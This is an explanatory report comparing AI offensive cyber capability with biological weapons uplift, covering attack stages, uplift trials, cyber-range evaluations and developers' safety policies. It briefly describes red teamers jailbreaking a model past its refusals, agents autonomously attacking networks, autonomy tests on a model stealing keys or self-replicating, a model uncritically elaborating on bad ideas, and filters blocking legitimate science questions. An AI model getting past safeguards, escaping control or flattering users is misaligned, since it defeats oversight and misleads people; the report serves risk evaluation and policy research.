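# Offensive cyber capability as a danger of frontier AI models, compared with biological weapons uplift

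## What do offensive cyber capability and biological uplift mean?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that build them publish policies on the severe harms these models might cause, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Specialists tend to use different terms for these two dangers. In biology, the usual term is uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the tools they already had. In computer security, the usual term is offensive cyber capability, which is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems or to carry out an intrusion. Unlike uplift, capability doesn't depend on who is using the model. The terms differ because the two kinds of attack work differently.

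### From flaw to damage: the course of a cyberattack

Many cyberattacks begin with a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. For example, if a program sends a file without checking who requested it, the missing check is the vulnerability, and a short script that sends the right request and collects the file is an exploit. *Information Security*, a set of lecture notes from Brooklyn College, defines an exploit more briefly as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system.

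A flaw is a zero-day if the software's maintainers do not know about it and so have not fixed it. The glossary entry *zero day attack*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also covers unknown flaws in hardware and firmware. Attackers can use known flaws too, because many owners are slow to install fixes. Some weaknesses lie outside the code. One NIST definition of vulnerability includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls, and an attacker who persuades an employee to type a password into a fake page can get in without a software flaw.

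A cyberattack continues after the attacker breaks in. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target, prepares a tool, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs software to keep access, controls it remotely, and finally achieves their goal, such as stealing data or disrupting a service. In a company network, the first machine seldom holds what the attacker wants, so they look for passwords or other credentials on it, use those to reach a second machine, and repeat. Security specialists call this lateral movement.

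A model could help at any of these stages, and people have already tried to use one. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Some users looked up publicly reported flaws, others wanted help with malicious scripts or more persuasive fraudulent emails, and some used a model to pick out sensitive documents from large stores of files. The researchers argue that the main danger is that AI could make attacks cheaper. Discovering one zero-day can take an expert months, and expenses of that kind have limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. A model that does part of the work cheaply would weaken that barrier.

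A model could also take many of the steps itself, since most of them consist of typing commands and reading the results. It would need a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. A language model on its own only produces text, so the harness runs the commands the model writes and returns the output, which the model uses to choose the next command.

Testers measure this skill with two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, the model must break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". A CTF is easy to score because the model either produces the string or doesn't, but it tests only one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can run a whole multi-step attack.

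The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built two such ranges. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The goal in the corporate range, called The Last Ones, is to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) outlines the harness AISI used there, a standard agent program with access to a common set of security tools. Long runs also used context compaction, which condenses earlier material so the model can keep working when the full record no longer fits in its memory.

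### From plan to release: the course of a biological attack

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) separates the planning and design of a biological attack from the physical work that follows. Planning and design are knowledge work. They include choosing an aim, gathering scientific and logistical information, and sometimes designing a change to a pathogen or toxin. A chatbot can help with these tasks, though Batalis notes that much of what it offers is already available elsewhere.

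The other side is physical execution, which begins with acquiring materials. An attacker who knows what to look for still has to obtain it, and some suppliers screen their customers and orders. Production comes next and is laboratory work, in which the attacker has to grow, handle and prepare living or toxic material. Release is also physical, but a contagious agent may then spread from person to person with no further effort by the attacker. Batalis presents these steps in sequence for simplicity but warns that people backtrack in practice, since a failed experiment can send them back to the plan.

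Planning and production overlap because a person at the bench can describe a failed step to a model and ask what went wrong. How much this can help a beginner is disputed, largely because of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to put into words and usually acquire by doing the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) counts the skills needed for complex protocols among the main barriers for novices. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* goes further and argues that threat assessments overrate written knowledge and underrate both hands-on skill and the difficulty of joining the stages into one working programme. If so, even a model that improved every written answer might change the outcome little.

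The AI developer Anthropic has reported a small piece of evidence pointing the other way. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with Anthropic's model Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may obstruct beginners less than many people suppose. The pilot is weak evidence in either direction because it had only eight participants and the protocols were fairly basic.

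### Uplift is a comparison

Even a flawless answer from a model provides no uplift if the person could have found the same answer with a search engine. So an uplift study needs a baseline. Researchers usually compare how well one group does with only the internet to how well a similar group does with the internet and a model.

Take an invented case. Of 100 people who attempt a task with the internet alone, 5 succeed. Of another 100 who also have a model, 10 succeed. The absolute uplift is the difference between the two rates:

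10% − 5% = 5 percentage points.

The relative uplift is their ratio:

10% ÷ 5% = 2, or twofold.

Both figures describe the same result, but they can leave very different impressions. If the success rates had been 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000, the relative uplift would still be twofold, but the absolute uplift would be only a tenth of a percentage point. The absolute figure is more direct for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the expected number of extra successes. That is five for every hundred attempts in the first case and one for every thousand in the second. Even the first trial would be weaker evidence than it seems, because if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that wide in roughly one trial in five.

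Measured uplift depends on the participants as much as on the formula. Suppose a skilled team succeeds 50 times in 100 without a model and 60 times with one. Its relative uplift is only 1.2-fold, but it gains 10 percentage points, twice what the beginners gained. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that states may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands. Lone actors mostly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and physical execution still holds them back. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

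Researchers also disagree about what should count as success. In Anthropic's trials of bioweapons planning, participants had up to two days to write an acquisition plan, which biodefence experts then graded. Participants who used a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored much higher and made fewer critical errors than those who had only the internet. The trials measured uplift in writing a plan, but did not test whether participants could have carried it out.

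The published figures measure different things. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) includes a computer-based study in which models raised the accuracy of 57 novices 4.16-fold, and a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, which found no significant uplift on its main measure and a modest benefit at intermediate steps. These results are compatible because the first study measured accuracy on a computer and the second measured laboratory work. The 4.16-fold increase in accuracy therefore doesn't imply a fourfold rise in the chance of making a weapon.

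An internet-only group may also receive AI help unintentionally, because search engines now build AI into their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, adds that participants may consult a commercial model after hours. Either would make the measured uplift smaller than the real uplift. The term "uplift" also has no settled definition. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, AISI ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants.

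### When the model acts by itself

Uplift means that a model helps a person do a task. A model acting autonomously does the task itself, choosing and carrying out the steps after somebody has given it a goal and the means to pursue it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish three cyber risks along these lines. Capability uplift lets more people launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift lets attackers do what they already could, but faster or against more targets. The third risk is new threats from autonomous systems, such as agents that scout and attack without step-by-step direction.

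AISI's tests on its corporate range show a model acting autonomously. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours for the range's 32 steps. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model later finished them in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI reports that it also completed the industrial range in 3 of 10. No human took any of the steps, though people built the environment, directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network alone once it has a foothold, but they don't show how it would perform against a well-defended one.

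An uplift study needs human participants and a comparison group, while a test of autonomous capability needs a model, a harness and a target, and testers can repeat it as often as their budget allows. The two concepts overlap, because a model that can complete an attack by itself gives an enormous uplift to any beginner who can start it. Such a model might also break into a system that its operator never meant it to touch, which is a danger an uplift study would miss.

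Physical steps limit what a model can do autonomously in biology. A model can write a protocol but cannot carry out the lab work itself. Automated laboratory equipment could do some of that work, and researchers have already connected language models to such equipment for chemical synthesis. Batalis judged in late 2024 that the worry about such automation was more realistic for chemistry than for biological engineering, which involves a greater variety of steps and requires keeping cells alive.

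### Elicitation, capability thresholds and dual use

Every test result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or computing time. A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to bring it out. On AISI's ranges, for instance, models got further when they had more computing time.

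A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Tests rarely show clearly whether a model has reached the threshold, so a developer may add the safeguards before it is sure. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons.

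Dual use means that the same knowledge or skill serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. The laboratory methods used to make a vaccine can overlap with those used to make a weapon, and defenders search for flaws to repair in much the same way as attackers search for flaws to exploit. In one project, AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a shared computing system. One found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data, and the model usage cost less than £150. The engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it.

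## Why did AI developers plan for biological weapons first?

Developers started with biology because a contagious agent can spread far beyond the people it first infects, so a single successful attacker might kill on a scale that few other weapons allow. Few people have the expertise to carry out such an attack, and that shortage has protected everyone else. Language models looked likely to weaken that protection because developers train them on scientific papers and books. Even a modest increase in the number of capable attackers would matter if one of them could cause a catastrophe.

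Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quotes him as warning that the medium term, by which he meant the next two to three years, posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he argued that some steps in a biological attack depend on specialised knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether models could supply that knowledge, and he reported that they could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that in two to three years AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers put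 appropriate guardrails in place.

A day later, Anthropic described the work behind this warning in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Leading biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours red teaming its model, which meant acting as attackers and trying to get harmful biological information from it. They used a version without the public product's monitoring and learned to jailbreak it by wording requests to get past its refusals. In most of the areas they studied, the model seldom produced accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, but in some it often did. Larger models did better. Anthropic judged that the model's advantage over the internet alone was "likely small today" but growing fast, and that the danger could become real in two to three years rather than five or more.

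Outsiders had little way to check any of this because Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive to publish. Anthropic also did not report a comparison group, and it listed comparing a model with a search engine among the important experiments still to run. The 2023 forecast therefore rested on expert judgement and the trend from smaller to larger models, not on measured uplift.

AI developers were already concerned about cyberattacks. Amodei told the senators that he suspected similar misuse might be possible in the cyber, chemical and nuclear domains, and AI companies' voluntary White House commitments of 21 July named both biosecurity and cybersecurity. Anthropic called its biology work a test project for a method that it hoped to apply elsewhere. When it revisited its priorities in September 2025, it gave two reasons for concentrating on biology, the severity of a spreading infection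 and easier access to materials. DNA synthesis had become cheaper, suppliers sold standardised kits, and basic laboratory equipment was widely available, so a lack of know-how was now a larger part of what held attackers back.

### Better scores, and safeguards before proof

Over the next two years the models' scores rose quickly. SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, developed one widely used measure, the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions ask what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged only 22% on the portions they took, which were in their own specialities. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reported that Claude had gone from below the expert score to comfortably above it within a year. METR (2026), a research organisation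 that evaluates frontier models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists in their own fields.

A model that scores high on such a test can often diagnose a problem that an expert has already described in technical language. A beginner in the lab has to notice the problem first, and then describe it well enough to get a useful answer.

Anthropic's small studies of early 2025 tested the danger a little more directly, because they involved people. Anthropic employees and outside participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and some with a recent Claude model as well. The groups with Claude seemed to do better, but even the best plan written with its help contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Of the experts who probed the model separately, some saw better knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation, while others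 found too many critical errors for an attack to succeed from end to end. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a malicious novice through the key practical steps, but thought they were getting closer to the threshold at which its rules required stronger protection.

Two months later, in May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4, though it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. These safeguards were part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's policy for catastrophic risks. They included filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model.

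Anthropic's policy required the ASL-3 standard when a model reached the threshold, and also when the company had not established that the model was far enough below it. The safeguards also took time to build. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them, because it expected that later models might. Starting early let Anthropic test and refine the filters before it had to rely on them. It kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 fell short of the threshold. Anthropic released the other new model of that generation, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 standard.

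The filters sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for the added protection. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule the danger out, and it did not claim to have proved that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions in 2025, for similar reasons.

### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

This planning assumed that a shortage of knowledge was a large part of what stopped people from making biological weapons. Some biologists doubt that. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Delicate experiments fail, and the experimenter has to work out why and adjust the next attempt. If that is the real obstacle, attackers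 lack tacit knowledge, and even a model that recites the literature perfectly gives them only information that was never scarce.

Anthropic responded to this objection in September 2025. It conceded that written plans are an imperfect stand-in for laboratory work, but argued that a capable model differs from a textbook or website because it can point to the reliable parts of a confusing literature and respond when someone is stuck. It added that a model might even put some hard-to-find know-how into words. Its only evidence that the practical barrier was lower than critics supposed was its eight-person pilot, in which beginners coped surprisingly well with or without Claude.

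To follow it up, Anthropic was co-sponsoring a much larger laboratory study with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. This was almost certainly a trial whose results came out the following February, since the Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded it.

### The trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models, and the researchers then assigned them at random to two groups. One group had the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other also had the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

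Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory run by Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. They worked on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they produced was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The staff told them what to achieve but gave them no protocols and no lessons on the equipment. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

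The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a gap that small.

The result doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished in either group that the trial was unlikely to detect anything short of a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

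Results on the single task of growing cells look better for the models:

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks completed | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell growing, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell growing, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant, and it deserves some caution because it is one of several comparisons. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit looks more likely than none, but the trial did not establish it.

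Even so, the result surprised the subject specialists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish. A member of the trial's team, writing for METR, reported that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat afterwards.

The details also fit neither side of the argument over tacit knowledge very well. Growing cells takes clean technique and a trained eye, and the researchers had expected novices to struggle with it, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, although much of that task is choosing the right fragments and reagents on a screen. Models should have helped with that part, since Anthropic had reported in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat human experts on written questions about this kind of work.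 In the trial, however, models frequently gave people incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the correct ones.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This should make the trial's result less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can give a beginner hands-on skill. The analysis also found that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026.

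Still, practical skill mattered. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching somebody handle cells teaches things that text does not. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Over the eight weeks, people with access came to see the models as less useful, while people without it grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

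The gains were far larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and found the 4.16-fold increase in accuracy mentioned earlier. Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had an expert score. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them. According to Hindustan Times, novices with models scored 28% on the virology test, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices evidently failed to get, or to recognise, many of the correct answers the models could produce. More practice or better software might close some of that gap without any improvement in the models.

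### What is known about the models of 2026

Anthropic's next substantial evidence came from a written test of experts, which it reported in April in its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. The company gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

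The 12 people who used Mythos Preview without its safeguards averaged 4.3 of these critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Their protocols were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. Groups this small give only rough estimates. In an earlier round, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, perhaps because they could spread their hours over four days instead of three.

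In a second trial, ten similar biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model, and considered the results consistent with those of earlier models. Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists question the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists praised its ability to pull together literature from several fields, but complained that it favoured needlessly complicated methods and elaborated on bad ideas without challenging them.

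Anthropic found it hard to tell whether the model had crossed CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, and kept strong safeguards in place. It was more confident that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

These results offer a rough check on Amodei's forecast, which covered July 2025 to July 2026. In these trials, in April 2026, Anthropic's most capable model did not fill in all the missing pieces even on paper, although trained biologists were using it with the safeguards off. This doesn't refute Amodei, who forecast a substantial risk rather than a certainty, and he was right that the help would grow.

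Participants in the Mythos Preview trials did no laboratory work, and none were novices. Hong and colleagues tested novices in a real laboratory, but the models they used are now more than a year old, and they cautioned against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. The obstacle is partly time. METR puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million, comparable to building a large benchmark, but the trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

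Trials of newer models can still compare their results with this baseline, in which about one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks in eight weeks with a good laboratory and no AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a larger effect, a fivefold uplift, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. From this baseline, a fivefold uplift would mean about a third of novices finishing.

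## Why did developers begin work on offensive cyber capability?

In 2023, developers listed cyberattacks alongside biological weapons among the severe risks of AI, although their models were still poor at hacking. They reasoned that few people have the skill to carry out a serious attack, but that a model could supply some of that skill or make attacks cheaper. They also thought an intrusion into a military or industrial system might be catastrophic. In 2024, models improved so quickly on hacking tests that preparing for the danger became more urgent.

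### A listed risk, 2023–24

OpenAI began recruiting outside specialists to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. It consulted more than 50 people, from fields including chemistry and law, and hired cybersecurity experts to test whether GPT-4 could help someone discover and exploit software flaws. OpenAI reported in its March 2023 *GPT-4 System Card* that the model could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough for it to read at once, but did poorly at building exploits for them. It was no better than existing tools for scouting a target or moving through a network, and worse than them at finding new flaws. It could help draft fraudulent emails, and OpenAI thought it continued a trend of "potentially lowering the cost of certain steps" in an attack.

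People who tested GPT-4 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons found that it sometimes saved them several hours of research compared with a search engine, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI had less evidence of danger in cyber, but it examined both areas. It said it had chosen areas partly because of risks already seen in earlier AI systems and partly because users were showing interest in them. It also admitted that its way of finding experts probably favoured the risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

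That July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House that again covered cyber alongside biology, as the US privacy group EPIC reported in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), apply to models more powerful than any then available. The companies promised to test whether such models could lower the barriers to making a biological weapon, or help people find vulnerabilities, exploit them or run a cyber operation. For cyber alone, they added that the same abilities could be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system", so they did not promise to keep hacking skills out of their products altogether.

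OpenAI announced a team for such risks, called Preparedness, that autumn. In a statement for the UK's AI safety summit, OpenAI said the team would track the risks of cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and models that could copy themselves and adapt. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a US Senate forum on 6 December that he wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements, and to forecast risks so that safeguards would be ready ahead of time. He named cybersecurity as a priority but did not explain why.

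OpenAI gave its reasons twelve days later in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It said that carrying out cyberattacks is a scarce skill generally learned from experience, so a model that could replace or speed up a professional would lead to better attacks or more of them. It added that the most valuable exploits, such as one that breaks into an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything, are also scarce, and that a model that could produce them would make them available to people with much less skill. OpenAI most feared a model that could find and exploit flaws in all software, because one person or group could then cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

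This is similar to the argument about biology, in which a shortage of experts protects everyone else until a model makes the expertise common. But the precedents for catastrophe were weaker in cyber. OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a 2026 interview, that the most expensive destructive cyberattack so far was probably Russia's NotPetya in 2017. He estimates that it cost more than $10 billion. If he is right, OpenAI was planning for attacks many times more expensive than any on record. It called its risk thresholds speculative.

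Anthropic was also concerned that a model might use hacking skills to escape human control. Nick Joseph, a co-founder who led the first stage of training its models, described the company's policy to 80,000 Hours in May 2024, though he noted that colleagues had worked out the details. The policy set red lines for certain dangerous abilities, including help with CBRN weapons and with very large cyberattacks. But several of the hacking tests he described belonged to a third category, autonomy. One task was to add an exploit to a popular open-source program, another was to steal an access key from a mock-up of Anthropic's service, and a third involved a worm that could spread to undefended machines. Joseph said a model able to do all of these might have many of the skills it needed to replicate by itself and "cause havoc".

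Google DeepMind published its policy that same month. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that AI advances might eventually bring risks beyond those of existing models. The first version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* covers biology, cyber, autonomy and the automation of AI research. It leaves chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons for a possible later version, although the company was already testing models for those dangers.

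Google DeepMind gave two reasons for including cyber in its framework. People with little expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations, and the company worried that automation would make such attacks far cheaper and allow them on a much larger scale. Severe attacks, such as those on national infrastructure, still required a lot of expertise and effort, but a model might help an amateur past the difficult steps. The company aimed to have the framework in place by early 2025, which it expected to be "well before these risks materialize".

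### The gains of 2024

By 2024, researchers had found stronger signs of danger than GPT-4's testers had. In a talk that year, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a Google DeepMind researcher cited work by computer scientist Daniel Kang's group, which had put language models in harnesses that let them act as agents. The agents hacked websites without human help and exploited real vulnerabilities, including zero-days. The researcher presented this as one of several early hints that AI might pose severe risks.

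Google DeepMind was running its own agent on three sets of CTF challenges. The researcher called the challenges toy examples designed mainly for entertainment and training, and said that none of the company's tests yet measured a level of skill that would justify drastic action. But the scores were rising quickly. Gemini 1.5 Pro came only two or three months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra but scored about 20% higher on most of the company's dangerous-capability tests. A few weeks of extra elicitation raised the scores by roughly another 30%.

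In March 2025, Anthropic called 2024 a "zero to one" moment for cyber. In less than a year, Claude had gone from solving under a quarter of the InterCode CTF challenges, a public set written for high-school competitions, to solving nearly all of them. On Cybench, another public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, compared with about 5% for the company's best model a year earlier. Anthropic described this as progress from high-school to undergraduate level.

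Five attempts make a score look better than one attempt would. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a challenge each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in five is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

The higher figure may be more relevant for an attacker who can easily keep trying, but an attacker who has to avoid detection may get only one try.

Another weakness of public challenges is that their solutions may have been in the model's training data. Anthropic wrote additional challenges to check for this and was confident that the improvement was real. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also shows improvement, with models completing just over 10% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025.

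In March 2025, Claude was still far from expert skill. It struggled to find flaws in compiled programs without the source code, and to scout and attack networks. In Anthropic's work with Carnegie Mellon University, no model could successfully attack simulated networks of about 50 machines by itself, though models did much better with a special set of tools. Anthropic judged that its models did not yet substantially raise the risk to national security, but it expected later models to need less help from such tools as they got better at planning.

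Work on cyber began before the gains of 2024. OpenAI had hired its first testers in 2022, and AISI says it has tracked AI cyber capability since 2023. The gains do help explain why developers gave it more attention. Anthropic worked with the security firm Pattern Labs to test its Claude 4 models on both CTFs and simulated networks. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) announced the results and called this a "crucial period for cybersecurity and AI". Claude Opus 4 was better than earlier models at changing its approach when something failed, but still had trouble keeping to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles. Anthropic was also quietly entering Claude in hacking competitions meant for people. By August 2025, it reported that Claude often placed in the top quarter, though Claude did worse than the best human teams on the hardest challenges.

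### The case for early warning

A developer that waits for proof of danger before preparing will probably be too late, because by then it already has the dangerous model and may be selling access to it. Preparation is slow, and models can improve a great deal in the meantime. Researchers have to build suitable tests, engineers have to design safeguards and look for ways around them, and governments need people who can understand a warning and act on it.

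Anthropic made part of this argument in July 2023, when it reported on its biology work. Models were showing only the first signs of such risks, and Anthropic saw a chance to study and reduce them before they became acute. It wanted to do more before the next generation of models arrived with new tools. It also expected governments to be useful partners because they already understood national security, and it was setting up a process for reporting its findings to them.

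When the chair of AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, arrived in June 2023, the responsible UK government department had one AI researcher. About a year later, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers and was still building its capacity to test models. Claude's rise on the school-level challenges, by comparison, took less than a year. By 2025, AISI and its US counterpart were testing Anthropic's models before release, and Anthropic used their results when deciding what level of protection Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed.

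An early-warning test also has to be easier than the ability it is meant to warn about. Joseph called such tests "yellow lines", which a model should cross before it reaches a red one. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines computing power with model size, the amount of training data and improvements in algorithms. The company wanted early-warning tests that a model would pass at least one such interval before it reached the dangerous level.

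Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, and the developer tests it at 12 units and again at 72. A test that only a dangerous model can pass would give no warning at 12 units, and by 72 the model would already be dangerous. Under Google DeepMind's rule, the model should pass the early-warning test by 10 units (60 ÷ 6), so the test at 12 would warn the developer.

It is hard to find a test that shows how close a model is to posing a real threat, because nobody knows in advance how far solving a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise is from breaking into a power company. A Google DeepMind researcher admitted that the link between the tests and the real threats was "very rough". The team was trying to measure how near a model was to passing a test it still failed. One method split the task into smaller steps and estimated the model's chance of completing them all. Another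 measured how much help the model needed from a person who picked the best of several suggested actions. The team hoped the amount of help would change smoothly from one model to the next, so that they could extend the trend and estimate when a model would pass.

Forecasts suggested there was little time. In an exercise that Google DeepMind ran in late 2023, superforecasters expected frontier models to reach some of its critical levels between 2025 and 2027. Such estimates can go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks almost three times as long, and the second nearly six times.

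Joseph thought conditional rules could win over people who doubted that models would ever be so dangerous, because a developer would need the strict precautions only if tests showed that a model had the ability. He also said the rules gave a company a commercial reason to finish its safeguards, since it could not release a model without them. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that this was enough, because companies might abandon their policies or fail to measure what their models could do, and some necessary safeguards might not exist yet. He also worried that the policies could mislead people into thinking the problem was fully handled. He still considered them a solid step forward, but thought they would eventually need to become law, with outsiders to run or audit them.

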